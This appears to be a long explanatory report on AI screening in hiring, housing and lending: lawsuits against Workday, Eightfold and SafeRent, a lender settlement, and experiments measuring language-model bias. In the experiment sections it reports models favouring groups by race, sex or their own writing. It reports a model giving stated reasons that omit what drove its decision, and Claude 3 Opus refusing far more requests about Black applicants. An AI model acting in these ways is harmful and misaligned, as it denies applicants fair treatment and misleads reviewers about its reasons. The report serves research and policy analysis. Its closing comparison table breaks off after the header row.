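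Unless a court blocks the Act, it applies to decisions made from January 1, even while the attorney general has to wait to enforce it. If an employer uses a covered ADMT to help reject an applicant on January 4, she should have an explanation by February 3. If it doesn't arrive, she can complain to the attorney general, who may not yet be allowed to act on the complaint.

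## Lawsuits against makers and users of screening software

US applicants could sue over biased screening under anti-discrimination laws long before any legislature wrote rules for AI. Employers, landlords and lenders are clearly responsible under these laws for how they treat applicants, whatever software they use. Software vendors have argued that the laws don't cover them because their customers make the decisions. Federal judges have let claims against vendors proceed in one hiring case and one housing case, but neither has ended in a judgment that a vendor discriminated.

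### When a software vendor is the employer's agent

In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and got none of them. One employer rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

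Workday replied that it was a software vendor and so not covered by federal employment discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lin agreed that Workday wasn't an employment agency, since it didn't find candidates for employers. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants. It made no difference that software did the rejecting, because courts look at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent performs it.

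Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they have no discriminatory intent. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor discriminated on purpose.

The judge also limited when a software maker counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the maker of the email program used to send the rejections. Mobley had alleged that Workday's tools did more than apply employers' criteria by rote, since they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

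The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't adequately alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate, but she let him continue with his claims of disparate impact.

Lin has since extended the case in two ways that matter to other vendors. In March 2026 she held that the federal age-discrimination statute protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the statute's disparate-impact provision doesn't cover outside applicants, so an older applicant's rights may depend on where she sues. In June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part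 And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, the law can apply to Workday's own conduct even if the applicant and the job are in another state. Workday can also be liable even if its customers aren't.

The June ruling also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use proxies for illness, such as medical leave. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* mentions employment gaps as another proxy. If that argument succeeds, the maker of a tool that marks applicants down for long gaps could face disability claims even though the tool receives no diagnosis.

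### What the Workday plaintiffs still have to prove

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group.

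Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) draws on Workday's filings to describe the three features in the case: Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider. Workday says that two different companies built the features, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs argue in their motion that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can decide once, for everyone, whether that logic disadvantages a protected group.

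Workday's strongest argument is that most of the 15,000 applicants can't show that its AI ever assessed them. To belong to the group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features. Many employers use Workday only to collect applications, and an applicant can't tell from the website which features are on. This is a fair objection to the size of the group, but the missing evidence is in the records of Workday and its customers.

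Another of Workday's arguments is weaker. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's claim that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and the nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. It would help a court to know the rejection rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert hasn't supplied rates by age because the data obtained from Workday don't include ages. An expert could estimate ages from graduation years (Mobley's CV shows that he graduated in 1995), but would have to defend the estimates.

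Workday has also tested its own products for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests its tools rigorously while withholding the data from the people suing it. The ruling gives other vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. New York City's law, by contrast, requires the employers it covers to publish the results of bias tests.

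Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few would, because proving how a ranking tool works costs far more than most people could recover over one lost job. If she lets the groups proceed, the plaintiffs must still prove that the tools caused a disparity, which Workday can try to justify.

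Suing the employer rather than the software maker is legally simpler, since the plaintiff doesn't have to prove agency. But two recent decisions, discussed in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026), show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding whether it used AI.

### Is a candidate score a consumer report?

On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose platform ranks applicants for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which doesn't require them to prove discrimination. This 1970 statute covers credit bureaus and background-check companies, and it applies to reports used for jobs and tenancies as well as loans.

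National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) reports that the two applicants allege Eightfold secretly scored people's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5 and compiled dossiers on them. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the platform allegedly labelled applicants "team player" or "introvert" before any human looked at their applications. Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) describes the scoring system as a proprietary large language model, so this case involves software closer to a general-purpose assistant than the other hiring case does.

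If the score is a consumer report, applicants get rights that discrimination law doesn't give them. An employer has to tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it has to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the agency, which normally has 30 days to investigate. She would therefore see a mistake, such as dates the software had misread, while the employer could still change its mind, which none of the laws in the earlier sections guarantees.

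Whether the statute applies depends on what Eightfold does with data. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The applicants say that Eightfold draws on outside sources. Jacobs reports in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that Eightfold's spokesperson denied this, saying its systems use only what candidates submit or employers share. Jacobs also notes the company's claim that its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles. Both statements could be true if Eightfold trained its models on those profiles but scores each applicant only on her own file.

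TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* argues that the statute regulates whoever does the reporting, not whoever builds the tool. The piece is right that a company selling database software doesn't become a credit bureau when customers store personal data in it, but a database doesn't predict who will succeed in a job. The statute covers "evaluating" information as well as assembling it, so the applicants have a reasonable case even if every fact came from the employer's own files. Eightfold's stronger defence is that it evaluates each employer's data on that employer's behalf, as an in-house recruiter would, and so isn't reporting to a third party.

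The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, supported the applicants' position in 2024 guidance that treated algorithmic employment scores as likely consumer reports, but it rescinded that guidance under the Trump administration. Eightfold moved the case from a California state court to the federal court in San Francisco. MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026) quotes the company's objection that the plaintiffs are invoking a law written for "a materially different industry". At the end of April 2026, the case was pending in the federal court and the main question was undecided.

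### Tenant scores and housing vouchers

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, under which a public authority pays much of the tenant's rent directly to the landlord. References from landlords showed she had paid her rent on time for 16 years. The management company turned her down because of a score from SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, and told her it did not accept appeals.

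Louis and another applicant sued SafeRent in 2022. They alleged that its score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and ignored the voucher. If a flat costs $1,600 a month and the voucher covers $1,200, the landlord's risk is mainly the remaining $400, but the score is calculated as if the applicant had to pay the full rent herself. Because Black and Hispanic renters are more likely to hold vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores, the plaintiffs argued that the practice had a disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. They also relied on Massachusetts law, which protects voucher holders directly.

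SafeRent argued, as Workday did, that its customers made the decisions, but in July 2023 the federal court in Massachusetts let the fair-housing claim proceed. The plaintiffs didn't need to show that SafeRent acted as the landlords' agent, because the Fair Housing Act prohibits anyone, not just landlords, from making a home unavailable for a discriminatory reason.

SafeRent and the plaintiffs then settled, and the court approved the terms in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing. For five years, it had to stop giving landlords scores for voucher holders in the screening products covered by the settlement, unless an independent organisation had validated the score for use on voucher holders. Landlords could still get the underlying records, but a person would have to read them and assess the applicant. The change to the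 product probably helps more renters than the money does, though it binds only SafeRent. No court decided whether the score was discriminatory or what a vendor would have to show to justify it.

### A lender's models in Massachusetts

The fourth case was against the lender itself. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used AI models to decide who got a loan and at what price.

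The Attorney General's office objected to two of Earnest's criteria. The first was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Two nurses with the same salary and debts could get different results because one had gone to a college where more people defaulted. The Attorney General alleged that using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The second criterion, a fixed rule that needs no AI, automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status.

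The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest hadn't adequately tested its models for unfair outcomes and had sent some applicants notices that didn't accurately explain why it had refused them. Under the settlement, Earnest has to test its models for fair-lending risks, keep written policies and records on how it uses them, and report to her office. The matter was settled without a trial, so no court ruled on whether using the default rate was illegal. The settlement shows that a state can investigate a lender's model under existing consumer-protection and lending law, without an AI statute.

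### The reasons a lender has to give

Earnest's notices matter because US credit law entitles refused borrowers to an explanation, which most rejected job applicants don't get. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses and has to send an adverse-action notice, the reasons it gives must be specific and must be the ones it actually used. Saying that the applicant didn't reach the lender's minimum score, or citing internal policy, isn't specific enough.

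A lender with a traditional scorecard can find the main reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's scores from those of a typical accepted applicant. Suppose accepted applicants typically score 40 points for income, 30 for time in their job and 30 for credit history, and a refused applicant scored 38, 12 and 27. She fell short by 2, 18 and 3 points, so the main reason is her short time in the job. She can check whether the lender has the right start date, or apply again in a year.

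Lenders have the same duty to give reasons when a model made the decision. In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told them that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to give reasons, and in a 2023 circular, that they couldn't just choose the closest reason on a sample form. The duty doesn't depend on those circulars, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

A language model makes it much harder to comply because, as with a CV ranking, the reason it gives may have little to do with how it reached the result. Suppose a loan officer gives an assistant a self-employed plumber's file and it recommends refusal. When she asks why, it cites his irregular income. The recommendation may have depended more on his address or on spelling mistakes in his covering letter. If the officer copies "irregular income" into the notice, the notice may be false even though both she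 and the assistant's developer acted honestly.

She could test the answer by evening out his monthly income in the file and rerunning the request several times. If the assistant still recommends refusal, but approves him once she changes the address, the stated reason was probably wrong and the lender may have a discrimination problem. But a file contains dozens of facts that can matter in combination, and few lenders will run these tests for every refusal. It is safer to have the model extract figures from the documents, check them, and let a scorecard decide. A loan officer could also decide herself and record her own reasons, as long as she isn't just adopting the recommendation and finding reasons for it afterwards.

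### The federal retreat from disparate impact

All three discrimination cases rely at least partly on disparate impact, which the federal government has been abandoning since April 23, 2025. On that day President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give enforcement of the doctrine low priority and to review their existing cases and rules. The agencies responsible for jobs, housing and credit have since moved in the same direction:

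- **Employment.** In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. The year before, it had filed a brief supporting Mobley's attempt to hold Workday liable.
- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development reduced its own enforcement, and in January 2026 it proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts.
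- **Credit.** In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to amend Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact. The proposal left the duty to give reasons in place.

Proposed rules can change before they become final, so lenders and landlords need to check the current text of both regulations.

The government mainly objects that the disparate-impact doctrine treats unequal results as a sign of discrimination even when nobody intended any. It argues that this pushes employers and lenders to balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits, and that such balancing is itself discrimination. For credit, it also argues that the statute has no language like the phrase "adversely affect" in Title VII and the age statute.

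Critics reply that unequal results alone don't make anyone liable. The plaintiff has to identify a practice that caused them, and an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. They also point out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and that lending regulations recognised the doctrine for decades. Their best argument about AI is that intent is often missing or impossible to find.

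The government's worry is more realistic for AI than critics tend to admit, though. An employer can explain why a driver needs a licence, but it can't easily show that a job required a ranking nobody can explain, so its easiest defence may be to adjust the results until they are even across groups. Still, it would be odd to excuse an employer from justifying a selection method because the method is hard to understand, when the employer can choose one it can defend.

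An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. A job applicant must complain to the EEOC before suing under Title VII. When the agency closes her complaint, it gives her a notice that lets her go to court, but she loses its investigation, including its power to demand the employer's records. That is a serious loss if she doesn't know how the software ranked her. A housing applicant can go straight to court with a disparate-impact claim. Credit applicants are in the weakest position because they have no Supreme Court decision to rely on and changing Regulation B removes their main support, though mortgage applicants can use the Fair Housing Act instead.

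States can fill part of the gap by enforcing their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. The California claims against Workday also rest on state law, which the federal order doesn't affect.

### Could the same theories reach OpenAI or Anthropic?

None of the four cases involves a general-purpose assistant, and no court appears to have decided whether the developer of one can be liable for a user's choice among applicants. The analysis below applies the existing rulings by analogy.

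Under Lin's distinction between Workday and a spreadsheet, the assistant is closer to Workday. When a recruiter pastes in ten CVs and asks for the best three without giving any criteria to apply by rote, the assistant helps determine who gets an interview. If courts look only at function, the assistant's is the same as the one Workday's tools allegedly perform.

The developer would argue that nobody delegated anything to it, whereas Workday sells its tools for screening and its customers buy them for that purpose. An agency relationship normally requires both sides to agree, and OpenAI's terms for individual accounts forbid users to make hiring decisions with output about a person. A recruiter who breaks those terms is therefore unlikely to make OpenAI her employer's agent. This defence is good for personal accounts but weaker for OpenAI's business customers, who may use the model in hiring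 if a human reviews the results. It is weaker still for Anthropic, whose policy specifically allows candidate ranking under certain conditions. Even so, a court might require more than permission, because permitting a use is not the same as agreeing to perform it for a particular employer.

A start-up that sells a hiring tool built on one of these models is much more exposed to liability, because it offers employers the same service that Workday does. The model's developer would be one step further removed from the employer, as a supplier to a company that might count as the employer's agent. Colorado's statute sets out how courts divide fault between such companies, but the federal statutes have no comparable rule.

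The theory in the Eightfold case fits an ordinary assistant poorly. If a recruiter supplies the CVs and gets a ranking back, the developer does evaluate information about people, but it didn't build the product to supply reports on them. The theory better fits an agent that searches the web for each applicant and writes up what it finds, because the agent also assembles information from outside the employer's files. Its developer could still argue that the product's purpose isn't to report on people, but an operator that sells the agent for background checks could not.

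The Fair Housing Act might apply more broadly than employment law because its wording isn't limited to landlords and their agents. A renter could argue that an AI assistant helped make a flat unavailable by labelling her a risky tenant. But she would have to show a discriminatory pattern across many renters, which may be harder than it was with SafeRent. SafeRent's score was one product with one method, whereas each landlord words his own request to an assistant. In credit, the duty to send a notice stays with the lender, and the developer of a general-purpose model probably isn't a creditor unless it regularly takes part in lending decisions.

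Applicants also have to learn that an assistant was involved before they can test any of this. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports few lawsuits over AI hiring tools so far, which experts think may be because many applicants don't know employers use them. Mobley could see Workday's name on the pages where he applied, but when a recruiter pastes a CV into ChatGPT, the applicant sees no sign of it.

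## Experiments on biased recommendations and on the people who review them

The lawsuits over screening software have not yet resolved whether any of it is biased. Researchers can test for bias more directly by sending a language model matched applications and comparing its answers. They have found bias in hiring and lending, though not always against the same groups. They have also tested human review, which most of the rules rely on. In the largest such experiment on racially biased AI, people mostly followed the AI's recommendations, even heavily biased ones.

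### How paired applications measure bias

In a correspondence experiment, a researcher makes two copies of an application that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name. A consistent difference in the answers must therefore come from that sign. Social scientists tested human employers and landlords this way for decades before language models existed. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

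The size of the bias is the average difference within the pairs:

- Gap = sum of (result with name A − result with name B) ÷ number of pairs

With "interview" scored as 1 and "reject" as 0, a model that would interview 52 of 100 applicants under one set of names and 45 under the other has a gap of 7 percentage points.

The method can test the effect of anything a researcher can write into an application. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested whether models prefer applicants who trust AI by taking 566 real CVs and changing only the attitude to AI in the applicant's self-introduction. The sceptical versions kept a professional tone and stressed verification and human oversight, so that a model wouldn't mark them down just for sounding hostile.

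The impact ratio that New York City requires compares groups of real applicants, who may differ in experience. A paired experiment removes those differences.

### Language models that rate job applicants

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, with names and pronouns that suggested an Asian, Black, Hispanic or White man or woman. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated each version from 1 to 5, based on the CV and a transcript of the applicant's video interview.

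The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though Mistral's models showed smaller differences. The researchers repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with reworded requests, with CVs alone, and with a mostly White district in West Virginia as the employer. The pattern persisted each time, even when they told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination.

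They also compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. If only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants succeeded more often than White applicants. If a 4 was enough, White applicants succeeded more often, and with a cutoff of 3 the groups were nearly equal. An auditor could therefore reach three different conclusions from the same ratings by changing the cutoff. Hiding names and pronouns changed these results little, and a statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

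Other researchers have found bias in the opposite direction. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests. As Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) explain in *No Thoughts Just AI*, those models converted each CV and job description into a list of numbers and ranked the CVs by how closely their numbers matched the job's, whereas Gaebler and colleagues asked chat models for a judgement. Developers train chat models further to give acceptable answers, and Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this training may leave biases that are hard to predict. An employer therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of tool holds for another.

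### How realistic details bring bias back

Early tests suggested that simply telling a model to ignore race, sex and age worked well at reducing discrimination. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) reports these tests, which used short invented scenarios.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the request looks more like a real employer's. (Marks works at Anthropic, whose models were among those tested.) They gave models real information-technology CVs and asked whether to interview the applicants, and every request included one of four instructions against bias. In the simple version of the request, the gaps were close to zero.

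The researchers then added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For Mistral Small, a model that anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. The largest average gap was 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Whenever realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

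Title VII protects White and male applicants too, so a preference against them can also be unlawful. How large a 12-point gap looks in a bias audit depends on the overall selection rate. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 38% of another, the impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths guideline. If it selects 90% and 78%, the ratio is 0.87, above the guideline.

The racial gap disappeared when the researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering, but it came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

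Carefully reading the models' written reasoning wouldn't have revealed the bias to a recruiter either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. While a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about, say, Black and White people, which gave them a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. They then adjusted every activation, v, as follows:

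- v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the activation's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about one group average 6 and texts about the other average 2, the adjustment moves every text to 4, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

The adjustment kept the gap below 2.5 points in every test. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni network, such as that of Howard University, a historically Black institution. Three of the four models lost about a point or less on a standard knowledge test, and the fourth lost 3.7 points. An employer can make this change to a model it runs itself, but only the developer can make it to ChatGPT or Claude.

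### CVs written by the model that judges them

Models can also favour their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new summary paragraph for each CV, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human-written one.

The major models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82%, even after the researchers controlled for writing quality. This figure is the difference between how often a model chose its own version and how often it chose the human's, so a model with a self-preference of 82% chose its own version about 91 times out of 100. Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of Meta's Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o did not consistently prefer its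 own summaries to other models'.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. At those rates, if 20 of every 100 applicants with human-written CVs were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 of every 100 who used the employer's model would be. The disadvantage for applicants who wrote their own CVs was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

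These figures probably overstate the effect on a full application. The judging model received only the two summaries, and half of the original summaries had 50 words or fewer. A recruiter's assistant would also have the applicant's jobs and qualifications, which should matter more than style. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

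Preferring AI-written text isn't discrimination based on a protected trait, so an audit by race and sex could miss it. But if older applicants use AI writing tools less, the preference could have a disparate impact on them.

### Mortgage applications

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's mortgage recommendations were biased against Black applicants. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of the 6,000 applications, and at what interest rate.

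The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 points higher. The label "Black" affected approval about as much as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. The gaps were wider for people with weaker credit. For a typical loan of $334,000 and a credit score of 654, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

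All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most also recommended fewer approvals. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved nearly everyone, so their approval rates could differ only slightly by race. In further tests on GPT-4 Turbo, applicants aged 70 also did worse than those aged 30, but results for men and women did not differ significantly.

Lenders don't normally give their software an applicant's race, so the researchers also tested less direct clues. With distinctively Black names, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 points. When they gave the applicant's city instead, the model suggested rates 0.06 points higher for applicants from the city with the largest share of Black residents in their state than for those from the city with the smallest.

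Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. Naming the lending laws worked less well. The mortgage request was a short list of facts, much like the simple hiring scenarios in which instructions also worked, so these results need not contradict those of Karvonen and Marks. The same sentence may not be enough when a lender pastes in a whole loan file.

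Both experiments included the same version of GPT-4, so a difference between models probably doesn't explain why the mortgage experiment found bias against Black applicants while the teaching experiment generally found bias in their favour. The task seems to matter, so a developer that tests its assistant on CVs learns little about how it treats borrowers.

None of these experiments covered tenants. The mortgage results are some cause for concern about tenant screening, because a landlord who asks whether someone is a safe tenant is also asking whether that person will pay, and usually gives the assistant the applicant's name. Researchers could test this with matched rental applications.

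### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited people online to choose candidates for 16 occupations and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them. Each person had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group the participant was in. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable.

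Participants first chose without AI, then made three more choices with AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real models had ranked CVs, and also reversed it to favour the other group. Participants had to pick three people, so nearly everyone favoured one side by two to one. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates.

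| Recommendations | High-paid jobs: AI | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards them | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

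Participants reproduced the moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and reduced the severe bias only slightly. If human review had removed the bias, every figure for people would be close to 50%. Participants could spend about 48 seconds on each CV, whereas a manager who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes has 15 seconds for each.

The participants had little reason to object to the AI's recommendations. The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was clearly wrong, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. The AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that reviewers would accept an obviously bad recommendation. Participants still picked that candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention and excluded those trials.

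### What might make review work better

People who were sceptical of the AI were still swayed by its bias in some cases. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant largely resisted severe bias when it matched a familiar stereotype, such as favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs. When the bias went against the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49% on average. They may have recognised only the bias that matched the stereotype.

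A smaller experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues supports this explanation. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach had 260 people choose between German and Turkish candidates and found that those who noticed the AI's bias relied on it less. An employer could therefore try telling reviewers which groups its tool tends to favour, but it would first have to test the tool.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how strongly people associate racial groups with social status by having them sort words and pictures quickly. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is only a promising sign. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference.

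Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they worked without AI, which may be the most useful result. A recruiter who writes down her own choices before opening the AI's ranking would be working under the same conditions, and Colorado's regulator at one point proposed to count such a record in a business's favour. The experiment didn't test whether people stick to their first choice once they see that the AI disagrees.

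Showing reviewers the AI's reasons is a less certain remedy. Some research has found that explanations reduce over-reliance, especially on difficult tasks. But if the reasons leave out race, as Claude's did, they could make a biased recommendation more convincing.

Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people reduce or amplify an AI system's bias. Their participants were members of the public, most of whom had little or no hiring experience. Neither experiment tested loan officers or housing officials, who might behave differently because they have training and must justify their decisions.

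### Instructions to discriminate

In the experiments above, the researchers added instructions against bias but none in favour of it, so they didn't test whether an assistant obeys a user who openly asks it to discriminate, for example by leaving out everyone over 50.

The closest evidence comes from models' refusals. In the mortgage study, Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even though the researchers retried each request up to ten times. When it gave a reason, it often cited the mention of race, but it hardly ever did so when the applicant was labeled "white". A lender would therefore have lacked recommendations for a much larger share of its Black applicants, even though the refusals may look principled. *Fairness Is Not Enough* describes a similar case in which Gemini refused to suggest occupations for any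 profile with a female name.

A proper test would give an assistant matched CVs and an explicit instruction ("no women"), a coded one ("someone who fits into a young team") or none. The researcher would have to compare the rankings as well as the replies, because an assistant could say it will ignore the instruction and still rank women lower. A useful variation would put the instruction in the operator's settings, where a recruiter using the product might never see it.

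### What the experiments can't show about real decisions

Paired experiments detect only a model's response to the detail that the researcher changed. A model that marks down long career gaps equally for Emily and Greg passes the test, even though this may exclude more women than men. Gaebler and colleagues therefore call the method a conservative measure of disparate impact. Names can suggest class or background as well as race, so even when results clearly differ between names, researchers can't tell exactly what the model reacted to.

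In both hiring experiments with chat models, the model judged each applicant separately, but a recruiter who asks for the best three of ten wants them compared. A slight preference may not matter if three applicants are clearly the strongest, but it could decide every close case. The average gap in ratings therefore doesn't measure how many people would lose an interview.

The requests were also simpler than real ones. Karvonen and Marks usually left out a detailed job description. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an ordinary chat model for underwriting. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be fairer, but the mortgage study found no steady improvement from one generation to the next.

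These experiments also don't show whether an assistant is more biased than the person it helps or replaces. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study in which automated CV screening cut the gap between men's and women's interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost. Those systems weren't chat assistants, but the results show that a flawed tool can still improve on human decisions.

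Real lenders may also be less biased than the mortgage experiment suggests. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that applicants' observable risk explained most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, part of which reflected other risk factors. That gap is far smaller than the 8.5 points GPT-4 Turbo showed when given the applicant's race, but close to the 1.3 points it showed when given only names. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of study measure different things.

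An employer could get better evidence by randomly choosing which vacancies its recruiters fill with an AI assistant's help and comparing who gets interviews with and without it. It would need to know the applicants' race, sex and age to make the comparison.

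## How the rules apply when someone asks an assistant to choose

Whether or not an assistant's answers are biased, asking it to help choose among applicants can create duties for the person who types the request. Small changes in the request change those duties. Five examples cover most of the range:

1. A recruiter asks for summaries of ten CVs.
2. She asks the assistant to rank the ten and name three to interview.
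3. She asks for the same ranking but tells the assistant to leave out anyone over 45.
4. A landlord asks which of four applicants to accept.
5. A lender has an agent approve or refuse small loans and send the letters.

The table assumes that everyone uses a business account, that each law applies where the request is made, and that all the duties, including the EU's, have taken effect. None of the court cases or penalties described so far concerned a request like these, so the entries are inferences from the wording of the rules. "Probably" and "unclear" mark the least certain ones.

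| Request | OpenAI's usage policy | Anthropic's usage policy | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
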